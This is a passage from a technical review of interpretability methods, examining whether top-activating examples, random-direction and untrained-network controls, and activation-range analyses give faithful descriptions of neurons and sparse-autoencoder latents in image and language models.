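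We would expect this if exaggerated examples led to descriptions of exaggerated cases. But De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute it to the generated texts for a latent being too similar to each other. On their measure, eight generated texts were about as varied as 2.2 completely different ones, compared with 2.9 for corpus passages. Choosing generated texts for variety rather than strength did not close the gap, so a lack of variety may not be the whole explanation. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of high activation from those of having a model write the text.

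### When an exaggeration helps and when it misleads

An exaggerated example helps a researcher find the property that increases a unit's activation, because the property is easier to notice there, especially next to an ordinary case. It misleads a researcher who assumes that ordinary cases look like it.

The linear unit shows how large this mistake can be. Someone who saw only its top ten examples, which average 5.3, might conclude that the unit responds to inputs above 4. But only about 2% of the members of A are above 4, while the unit's activation is positive for every input above 1, which includes 84% of A. "Inputs with higher values than B" would be a better description, because it gives the direction in which activation increases without requiring an input to be as extreme as the examples.

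## Can top examples look coherent without a concept behind them?

Even an exaggerated example shows something real about a unit. But top-activating examples can share an obvious theme that comes mostly from the search corpus, and a random direction can produce a list that looks just as meaningful.

### One neuron, three themes

Neuron 221 in BERT seemed to respond to questions about songs, but its top examples from other kinds of text showed different patterns. When Bolukbasi and colleagues searched 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the neuron's top examples included sentences about Everton football club's stadium plans in June 2006, a pilot who rammed a German bomber in September 1940, and a new contract for the band Queen in August 2010. All three begin with a date, so the neuron might seem to represent historical events. Among sentences from online novels, the top examples described people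 taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

To find out how common this is, the researchers picked 25 neurons and 33 directions at random. Each direction was a randomly weighted sum of all 768 activations, and they sorted sentences by that sum as they did for a neuron. They also drew 29 random sets of ten sentences. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random set.

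| Source of the ten sentences | Both people found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random set | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Sorting by activation clearly brings related sentences together, because random sets of sentences rarely share a pattern. But the top sentences for random directions share a pattern as often as those for neurons, so a pattern isn't evidence that a neuron is special. The patterns were also about equally strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. The samples are small, though, so a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

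The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, but a neuron that represents a single concept could still show several. If a neuron represents questions about songs, its top ten in a corpus with no such questions would contain whatever came closest. Comparing activations can help test this. If sentences about dates activate neuron 221 as strongly as questions about songs do, "songs" is wrong, but if they activate it far less, "songs" could still be right. Across all neurons and pairs of corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time, which means many of the lists came from different parts of the activation range.

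### Why a random direction can have a theme

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. One is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences form clusters by topic.

We can picture each sentence as a point on a flat map, with 1,000 sentences about music clustered to the east, 1,000 about cooking to the north, and two other clusters to the west and south. Each cluster is 10 units from the centre of the map and has a standard deviation of 1. If we sort the sentences by how far they lie along an arbitrary direction, say 30 degrees north of east, the music sentences average 8.7 and the cooking sentences average 5. The top ten will all be about music, even though the direction doesn't point at the music cluster. Only a direction almost midway between two neighbouring clusters would give a mixed list.

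The corpora also occupy different regions of activation space. The researchers found that a simple classifier could usually identify which of the four corpora a sentence came from using its activations. In another corpus, a different cluster may therefore lie furthest along the same direction, and the top ten examples will then have a different theme.

To test the role of clusters, the researchers checked whether the sentences in a top ten were as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours in the corpus. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one (p = 0.0004). They conclude that the patterns come mainly from local similarity. But both values are low, so the result is stronger evidence that local similarity contributes to the patterns than that it explains most of them.

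A few unusual sentences also appeared among the top examples for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the furthest 1%, or even the furthest 10%.

The remaining cause is that people may see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction, and another found 1.6.

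### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues call a cluster like the one for music a local concept. Sentences about music are close together, but there is no direction in which they become increasingly common regardless of the starting point. A global concept has such a direction, so if mathematics were one, moving along its direction would lead to more sentences about mathematics wherever one started. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region where one corpus lies.

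To look for these directions, the researchers divided each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often particular words appeared in each fifth. In the Quora questions, for instance, "quick" became steadily rarer as neuron 275's activation rose. If the order of the fifths were random, a word's frequency would rise at every step or fall at every step 1.7% of the time. In each corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs had such a steady trend, but only 1.9% had one in all four corpora.

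About 1.6% of combinations rose in all four corpora or fell in all four. That is a small share, but if trends in the corpora were unrelated, it would be only about 0.06%. Some neurons are therefore consistently linked to certain words, although mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and "was".

This test uses the whole activation range, and the patterns it reveals might not be visible in the top ten examples. If a direction combined ten global concepts, each of its top ten sentences might illustrate a different one, and the list would seem to have no pattern.

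These results come from one 2018 model, almost all from its final layer, with one activation per sentence. An informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same illusion. The figures may not carry over to neurons in MLP layers. The network applies a function to each of those neurons separately, which could make single neurons more meaningful than arbitrary directions. Tigges and colleagues also used random directions as a baseline in their 2026 work on newer models.

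### Random directions in image networks

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions in image networks. The images that most activated a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit, though the researchers judged this by eye. They concluded that single units were no better to inspect than random directions.

Bau and colleagues tested the same idea with their overlap score. They applied a random rotation to the channels of an image network, which replaces each channel with a mixture of all of them without losing information. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of this work, reports that individual channels were a better match than the mixtures for most of the concepts compared.

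These findings are compatible. Coherent top images are easier to get than a good match to a labelled concept across a whole dataset, so a random direction can have top images that look alike and still match no labelled concept well.

### What an untrained network can produce

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it shows which patterns can appear without learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this control to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found brain activity that seemed related to emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of places tested.

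In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder. It then judged whether marked tokens in passages fit the description, a test called fuzzing. As another control, the researchers replaced each token's input to the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word never had the same input twice.

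In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap in a one-layer model.

Latents from random networks scored well largely because many respond to a single token. The top examples for one latent mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The model described the latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, missing that the examples all contain "Stark". A random network can produce such a latent because it still turns the same token into similar numbers each time. Simulations suggested that random weights can preserve the structure already in text, and perhaps strengthen it.

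Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's top activations were spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks but tended to stay low in random ones. Some latents from trained networks responded to many different tokens and still had a description that scored well, which makes them better candidates for something the network learned.

The researchers conclude that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have found anything of interest in trained models, but they don't conclude that the autoencoders find nothing. The latent for "Stark" does respond to "Stark", so its top examples are not an illusion in the way that neuron 221's may be, but they aren't evidence that the network learned a concept.

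In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction. Descriptions of these latents predicted whether a passage would activate them with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for an ordinary autoencoder and 50% for guessing. However, training could still change the directions considerably, by up to 37 degrees. In a stricter version, they randomly set and then froze the weights that determine which passages activate each latent. Only about 30% of those latents had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

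The scoring can be at fault. In fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, passages that did not activate the latent averaged 3.6 marked tokens, compared with 1.9 for passages that did. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a rule that only counted the marks was right 97% of the time, while language models that read the descriptions were right 84% of the time. Applying the rule required knowing how many marks the non-activating passages had. Chen found no sign that the language models used this shortcut. The shortcut probably doesn't explain the results for random networks either, because the noise control would then have scored well too.

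A simple safeguard is to shuffle the descriptions among the latents. On passages without these clues, one model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 with shuffled ones.

### Does a description hold in another language or script?

A latent may track a real concept and still have a description that overstates what it tracks. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert exactly between them, so the script can change while the wording stays the same.

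Karne selected latents in the language model Gemma-3-27B that were active at the end of both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose Neuronpedia descriptions were about content. If the descriptions are right, the latents should also be active for other versions of the same sentence. The table shows how often they were inactive at an early and a late layer of the model, which has 62 layers.

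| Version of the sentence | Inactive at layer 16 | Inactive at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

For example, one latent described as "Olympic athletes" was active for a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian written in Latin script, but not in Serbian written in Cyrillic. A reader could not tell this from the description. In a manual check of some of the latents that missed sentences, the descriptions were mostly accurate for the top examples.

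The latents seem to carry meaning across languages. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase shared 39% of the latents active for either, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. But the misses increase roughly as a language or script becomes rarer on the web, where English accounts for 40% to 45% of pages and Serbian for less than 0.3%. This fits the idea that latents respond most reliably to forms of text that were common in training, although Karne could not test it directly.

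Karne's method selected latents that were active in English and Russian, which makes those languages look somewhat better than they should. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. The test also used only the last token of each sentence, and when one latent was inactive, a related one may have been active instead.

### How much do scores depend on the procedure?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much a latent's score changes when researchers make different choices. They used autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. For each change they calculated

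$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variation in scores from one latent to another, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variation in the same latent's score when the procedure changes. A value of 1 means that the change makes no difference. A value near 0 means that the scores reveal almost nothing stable about the latents, and estimates can fall slightly below 0.

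The table gives two kinds of score. In simulation, a language model predicts the activation on each token from the description. In detection, it predicts which passages activate the latent.

| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
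| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a description barely changed these two scores, but changing the corpus changed them a lot. Some of this may be legitimate, since a latent for computer code should score worse on Wikipedia. That can't easily explain why the ten latents with the best simulation scores on one general collection of web text overlapped less than chance with the top ten on another. Drawing new examples from the same corpus often had just as large an effect, so part of the apparent effect of the corpus is probably sampling noise.

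Averaging hid most of this instability. The average simulation score for Pythia stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four corpora, even though the scores of individual latents changed a lot. The type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7% of the variation in those scores, while the random draw accounted for 59%. A researcher who compares two autoencoders on a single draw could therefore mistake luck for a real difference. Each corpus had only about 320,000 tokens, less than a sixth of the Neuronpedia corpus for the "clamping" unit, so the noise may be smaller in larger searches.

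Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest measuring this kind of noise by resampling. They draw 100 new versions of a corpus from the original, label the neuron on each, and report enough concepts to cover at least 95 of the 100 results. A neuron gets several concepts only if its label is unstable. But all the versions come from the same source, so resampling the Quora questions would probably leave neuron 221 with questions about songs nearly every time.

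### Text that ordinary corpora leave out

A second corpus can expose a mistake only if it contains the right kind of text. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters raised this in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about work by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind Tigges and colleagues' paper. The writer asked which prompts and documents Goodfire had used, and proposed testing its descriptions of neurons on less ordinary text, such as gibberish, invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, "glitch" tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and malicious prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards.

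The post argues that people study the inside of language models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations, so a description that works only on familiar text would be of little use for that. It proposes these tests but reports no results. A failure on gibberish would not make a description wrong about ordinary text, just as the failures in Serbian did not make "Olympic athletes" wrong about English. Failures on malicious prompts would matter more, because people who monitor a model need the descriptions to hold there.

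### Which control tests which mistake

| Possible mistake | Control | Result that would expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The reader sees a pattern in unrelated examples | Random sets of examples, judged blind | Readers find patterns in random sets just as often |
| The unit represents the theme of its top examples | A second corpus, including the activations | Other themes appear at similar activations |
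| A coherent list shows that the unit is special | Random directions in the same network | Their lists are just as coherent |
| A coherent list shows that the network learned the concept | The same network with random weights | Its lists are just as coherent |
| A high score shows that the description is good | Shuffled descriptions | The scores hardly fall |

These controls can't replace each other. The top ten sentences for a BERT neuron are much more coherent than a random set, but a second corpus still casts doubt on "songs" as the concept for neuron 221. The "Stark" latent came from a network that had learned nothing, yet it would pass the second-corpus test, because "Stark" would probably top the list in any corpus that contained it. A random direction in a trained network can't serve as a control for learning, because its top examples may be coherent due to clusters the network learned.

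*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests further controls, such as resetting only one part of a network or using a copy from partway through training. These could help show where in the network a pattern comes from or when it appears.

If random directions or an untrained network produce equally coherent lists of top examples, the unit may still represent a concept, but the researcher needs other evidence to show it, such as a trend that continues across the whole activation range in several corpora.

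## What makes a unit respond below its maximum?

To find out whether a trend continues below the top examples, a researcher has to look at inputs that activate the unit less strongly. Those inputs might contain:

1. the same concept, more weakly or less clearly present;
2. a broader concept, of which the top examples are a special case;
3. a different concept;
4. nothing relevant, because the activation is noise or interference from other things the network represents.

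Any of these could lie below the same ten top examples, and one unit can show several of them at different levels.

### Splitting the activation range

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) labels image units at five levels of activation. It builds on the overlap score of Bau and colleagues, which uses only the top 0.5% of a channel's activations, and on Mu and Andreas's later version, which allows combinations of concepts, such as "street and not sky".

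For each unit, La Rosa and colleagues collected the non-zero activations at every position in every image. A clustering algorithm called K-means sorted them into five bands, with boundaries that keep the values in each band close to the band's average. For each band $b$, they then searched for the combination $L$ of three concepts with the highest score:

$$\text{IoU}(L, b) = \frac{\sum_x |M_b(x) \cap S(x, L)|}{\sum_x |M_b(x) \cup S(x, L)|}$$

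Here $M_b(x)$ is the part of image $x$ where the activation falls in band $b$, and $S(x, L)$ is the part where human labels match the combination $L$. The main results come from the last layer of ResNet18, an image-recognition network. Adding more than five bands mostly produced the same labels again.

Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's range into 11 evenly spaced intervals because they thought earlier evaluations, including their own, had relied too much on top examples. One of the researchers scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. His scores took into account how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the unit's activations and effect on the output.

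The median interval for latents scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. Intervals with higher activations fitted the explanations better than those with lower activations. The rater scored only about 2.5 of the 11 intervals per unit on average, so the scores are better evidence of a general trend than of how any one unit behaves.

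### Noise and interference

La Rosa and colleagues found that labels in the lowest band were often just lists of colours, such as "black or blue or grey", and that the same few labels recurred across many units. When they applied the method to untrained networks, every band received labels like these. They concluded that the method produces such labels when activations are random, and call a band with one of these labels unspecialised. The table shows how often bands were unspecialised in 128 randomly chosen units from each of two networks.

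| Band | Unspecialised in ResNet18 | Unspecialised in DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% |

The ResNet18 layer replaces negative values with zero, so its lowest band is just above zero. The DenseNet161 layer allows negative activations, so the values near zero fall in the middle bands. So in both networks, the unspecialised activations are closest to zero. Strongly negative activations in DenseNet161 usually had a specific label. A search for the highest activations would miss this, as it would for the neuron that pushes towards "John".

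The overlap score alone would not have revealed the noise. In ResNet18, the score averaged 0.27 in the lowest band and 0.09 in the highest. Common colours and weak activations both cover a large area of most images, so they overlap a lot without any special connection. Someone who compared only the scores might conclude that a unit's weakest activations are the best understood.

Interference can also make a latent activate weakly on inputs that don't contain its concept. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent's direction might be at a slight angle to the concept's true direction. If the angle is 20 degrees, an input with a strength of 10 along the concept's direction would activate the latent at $10\cos 20° \approx 9.4$. An input without the concept, but with a strength of 10 along the unrelated, perpendicular direction that the latent is tilted towards, would activate it at $10\sin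 20° \approx 3.4$.

Suppose unrelated inputs never activate the unit above 3.4. Every activation above 3.4 then involves the concept, so the top examples suggest that the unit responds only to that concept. Below 3.4, unrelated inputs appear as well. These may share a clear theme of their own, so a researcher could easily mistake interference for a second concept.

### The same concept, more weakly present

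Weak activations can also look like noise because the test for the concept is too strict. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to DNA sequences. To identify DNA automatically, they tested whether text looked like a random string of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten randomly chosen examples with activations above 6 were DNA sequences, but many weaker activations were on text that failed the test.

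The researchers then read a sample of cases from different activation levels where the latent and the test gave different results. In all but two, the latent was right about the DNA. For example, the test failed on sequences with spaces between groups of letters. It also failed on the characters "5'-", which are not DNA themselves but are a good sign that a DNA sequence comes next. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed.

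An automatic test could therefore have led the researchers to dismiss some of the latent's most informative activations. Checking by hand was practical because DNA is easy to recognise. It would be much harder for a concept such as deception, where people may disagree about whether a weak example counts.

### A broader concept

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* examines a model that sorts news articles into four categories. The strongest activations of one latent are on words such as "bombs" and "weapons" in passages about nuclear weapons. Its weaker activations, between 1.58 and 2.02, are on "troops", "threat" and "operation" in passages about other conflicts. The study describes these as relating to international conflict more broadly. But one of the six examples is about a prime minister's political plans, so the concept might be broader still.

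*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger language model from Anthropic. The strongest activations of one latent are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent responds more weakly to references to similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions.

To measure how well the latent's description fits at each level, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations from 0 to 3:

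| Score | How the description relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the passage |
| 1 | Only vaguely related, or related to a part of the passage away from the highlighted text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

They did this for four latents, including one for brain sciences and one for transport infrastructure. Inputs that strongly activated a latent all fitted its description well. But the researchers had picked these latents because they seemed easy to describe, so the result doesn't show how well descriptions fit latents in general.

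The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates from the published graph that the Golden Gate Bridge description fits fewer than 10% of the latent's activations, and that the median activation was scored as irrelevant to the bridge. It compares naming the latent after the bridge to calling water "the drowning liquid". The post asks Anthropic to report the share of activations in each interval of activation strength, because evenly spaced intervals give rare strong activations as much space on the graph as common weak ones.

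A reply to the post argues that larger activations should count for more, since they have larger effects on the model. Weighting by activation is a reasonable way to measure how much the description explains, but a description that fits most of a latent's total activation could still be wrong about most of the inputs that activate it. Someone using the latent to detect a concept would need to know both how much of the activation the description fits and what share of the inputs.

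The ratings also depend on the wording of the description. A passage about another famous bridge would get a low score for "Golden Gate Bridge" but might get a 3 for "famous landmarks", so a low-scoring activation isn't necessarily noise; the description may be too narrow. But a passage about another landmark should probably get at least a 1 for being vaguely related. If the post is right that the median activation scored 0, a broader concept of landmarks can't explain most of the weak activations.

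In image-network layers that replace negative values with zero, La Rosa and colleagues found that lower activations matched general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones matched more complex objects. They call this shift progressive specialisation. For instance, unit 455 in ResNet18 responds to streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rises.

The weaker activations also tended to surround the object that produced the strongest ones. This may partly be a side effect of enlarging the last layer's coarse grid of activations to match the labelled images. If enlarging it smooths the values between neighbouring positions, it will put a ring of intermediate activations around every peak. The label for that ring would then describe whatever is usually next to the object, even if the unit doesn't respond to those surroundings.

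Zhou and colleagues illustrate a similar shift with one latent from DINOv3, an image model, by generating images at increasing activation levels. The images at lower levels showed green surfaces with lines like those of a tennis court, often without a clear ball. At higher levels, they consistently showed a tennis ball, in more varied surroundings.

A tennis ball isn't a kind of court, so this counts as a broader concept only if the latent represents tennis as a whole. It might instead represent tennis balls and respond weakly to courts because the two often appear together in photographs. Showing the network an empty court and, separately, a ball in an unusual place would help test this, though a strong response to the ball would fit both explanations.

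### A different concept

Some weak activations have no obvious connection to the strong ones. Unit 368 in ResNet18 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. A description based on any one of those ranges would miss the other two.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected the labels of 128 units and judged that about 85% were polysemantic across the whole range of activations. The other 15% or so responded to related concepts in every band. Mu and Andreas, who looked only at the highest activations, had found that 31% of units were polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues warn that their judgements were subjective and the numbers only indicative.

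The increase from 31% to 85% may seem to show that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones, but giving each unit five labels also creates more chances to find something unrelated. If each label independently had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, the probability of finding at least one such label among five would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.31)^5 \approx 0.84$$

This comparison is only rough, because the labels for one unit are not really independent and concepts in different bands can be unrelated. Still, the increase could occur even if every band were equally mixed.

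Some weak activations are hard to classify as either related or unrelated. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* also describes a latent that activates most strongly on references to the Space Shuttle. It activates more weakly on mentions of a space probe, the verb "shuttled" and the USS Enterprise. A space probe is related to the Space Shuttle, but "shuttled" only has a word in common with it. One of the shuttles was also named Enterprise, so the latent may be responding to words that often appear in shuttle stories, whatever they mean in a particular sentence.

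### Can people predict the weaker responses?

If weaker activations were just fainter versions of the strongest ones, people who had seen the top examples might predict them fairly well. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with two image networks, ResNet-50 and a version trained on images with captions. They again asked people which of two new images would activate a unit more, but took the new images from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation instead of the top.

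People had scored about 80% with the most extreme images. They did much worse even at the 99th percentile, and their accuracy fell further as the images became less extreme. When the reference images were synthetic, making the task harder reduced accuracy almost to the 50% expected from guessing. The units people predicted best in the easy task were not reliably the ones they predicted best in the harder tasks.

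An image at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations is still a strong case by most standards. But in a collection of a million images, 10,000 would activate the unit more, so someone looking at the top nine would probably not see anything like it.

We can't tell from these results what the weaker images showed. It might have been something different from the top examples. But even if they showed the same concept less clearly, choosing between the two images in each pair would have been harder because their activations would have been more similar.

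Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the images that activate a unit less strongly might form a separate group with its own peak in the distribution of activations. They found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, so they expected the unit to behave similarly across the images they had used. They illustrated this with 15 units from a third network, GoogLeNet.

A single peak in the distribution of a unit's activations is weak evidence that the unit responds to only one kind of input. In the earlier example, a unit responds strongly to kind A and more weakly to the much more common kind B. The distribution peaks at about 3, the average for kind B, and then falls steadily. Kind A doesn't produce a second peak because enough kind B inputs fall in the same range to hide it.

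### Which pattern resembles graded membership?

A weaker presence of the same concept is the best match for graded membership, but even this may be closer to typicality. A DNA sequence with spaces in it is atypical but still DNA, just as a penguin is still a bird. The characters "5'-" are a better candidate for partial membership because they are closely connected to a sequence without being part of it.

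Arabic script makes up 25% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent is barely active and 98% of those with an activation above 5. Apart from characters that several scripts share, such as punctuation, each token is either in Arabic script or not, so these figures measure the share of tokens in Arabic script at each activation level. They could easily be mistaken for graded membership, because they could be two points on Hampton's S-shaped membership curve.

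The probability that a token belongs to the concept rises with the latent's activation, but the degree to which it belongs does not. Even the weakest activations indicate a higher probability. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens overall, but it is about 190 times as common among tokens that barely activate the latent.

To find graded membership, we would need a separate judgement of how far each input belongs to the concept. The ratings by Templeton and colleagues come close, since they include intermediate scores. But a score of 1 or 2 can mean either that the text is loosely related to the description, which would suggest partial membership, or that clearly related text appears elsewhere in the passage, which would not.

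A weaker activation reflects partial membership in a concept only under some interpretations of the latent. If the news latent represents international conflict, nuclear weapons are its best examples, and a passage about troops is a full but less typical member. If it represents nuclear weapons, the same passage is a marginal case or not a member at all. The activations are identical under both interpretations, so we need other evidence to choose between them, such as the latent's effect on the output.

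A unit's weak response to a different concept doesn't resemble graded membership, because a closet is not a weak example of a windmill. Each concept could have its own strong and weak cases, but they would not form a single scale. Noise doesn't resemble graded membership either. In Hampton's model, membership is exactly zero below a certain similarity, whereas a unit can be slightly active on inputs unrelated to its concept. Researchers therefore need a way to decide which activations to ignore, and a comparison with an untrained network justifies a cut-off better than picking a round number does.

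### How common is each pattern?

| What the weaker activations contain | Example | How often researchers have found it |
|---|---|---|
| The same concept, more weakly present | DNA with spaces | No count |
| A broader concept | Conflict in general, below nuclear weapons | No count |
| A different concept | Windmills, closets and amusement parks | Unrelated concepts somewhere in the range for about 85% of 128 image units, judged subjectively |
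| Noise | Lists of common colours | In the lowest band for 93% of 128 ResNet18 units, and in the second-lowest for 37% |

La Rosa and colleagues found related concepts in every band for 15% of image units, but they did not count weaker cases of the same concept separately from broader concepts, so the 15% could include both. For language models, *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* says latents commonly have a clear focus at the highest activations and noisier activations below, but it gives two examples and no count. Bricken and colleagues' scores show that explanations fit less well at lower activations, but they don't show how often this is because of noise, a broader concept or a different one.

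The figures for image networks are also counts of units or bands, not of individual activations. K-means can put very different numbers of activations in each band, and when most activations are weak, the lowest band will usually contain the most. Noise could therefore account for a large share of a unit's activations even if four of its five bands have a specific label.

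## Do a unit's weaker responses affect what the network does?

A list of top-activating examples leaves out nearly all of a unit's weaker responses. This would matter little if the network's output hardly depended on them. Researchers can test this with ablation, but the results of two such studies seem to conflict. In an image network, a unit's strongest inputs accounted for only a small part of its effect. In a language model, removing more than 90% of the activations in one kind of layer while keeping the strongest did little damage.

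### The share of a unit's effect that comes from its top inputs

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, worked with ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. They set one channel at a time to zero and measured how the output changed on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The impact of channel $k$ on an image $x$ is

$$I_k(x) = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)}{2}$$

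$\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x)$ is zero if the network is right about the image both with and without the channel, or wrong both times. Its value is 1 divided by the number of images the intact network gets right if the channel changes a wrong answer to a right one, and minus that amount if the channel does the reverse. $\Delta L_k(x)$ is the loss with the channel minus the loss without it, as a fraction of the network's total loss on all images. Loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answer, so the impact is positive when the channel helps.

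Oikarinen and Weng then sorted the images by the channel's average activation, from highest to lowest, and calculated what they call Top Impact:

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta |D|} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x \in D} |I_k(x)|}$$

$D$ is the set of images, $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th image in the ranking, and $\beta$ is the fraction of images to include from the top. If a channel mattered equally for every image, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of its effect.

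| Images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% (1,000 images) | 2.7% | 14% | 10% |
| Top 10% (5,000 images) | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% (25,000 images) | 55% | 85% | 77% |

Each of the 100 top-activating images accounts for about 7.6 times as much of the effect as an average image, but 100 images are too few to account for much of the total. MILAN, an automatic method for describing units, uses only the top 15, which account for about a quarter of one percent of the effect.

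The effect may be less spread out than these figures suggest. A channel may rarely be at zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can disturb the network. If a channel's activation were 5 on every image, it would carry no information about the images, but setting it to zero could still change the output on all of them. Replacing each activation with the channel's average would avoid this problem, and Oikarinen and Weng use the average as a baseline in a later test.

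The formula also adds up absolute values. If removing a channel slightly raises the loss on half the images and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the average loss stays the same, but every image still counts towards the channel's total effect. Top Impact is a share of each channel's own effect, so it doesn't show whether that effect is large or small.

### Skiing at the top, dogs lower down

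A unit's weaker responses can matter and still show the same concept as the top examples. Oikarinen and Weng found both this pattern and a different one in the last group of layers. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout its range, with different types of birds at different levels. Neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dogs and similar animals. The methods they compared with their own described only the snow and skiing. (Sled dogs might connect the two, though the researchers treat them as separate roles.)

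Their alternative is to describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in the image and $w_i$ is its weight. For neuron 136, the sum begins with 2.78 times snowmobile, 2.60 times ski and 1.97 times sled. The method chooses the weights to predict activations on all the images in a training set, so weaker responses count as well.

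These descriptions predicted the activations of ResNet-50's second-to-last layer better than earlier methods. Predictions from the better version had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this disturbed the network's loss. On a scale where 1 is a perfect replacement and 0 is no better than always using the unit's average, the new descriptions scored 0.07 and the best earlier ones 0.02. Covering the whole activation range helped, but the descriptions still missed most of what these units do for the network.

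### Removing the weakest activations in a language model

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. An additional expert, called the shared expert, processes every token.

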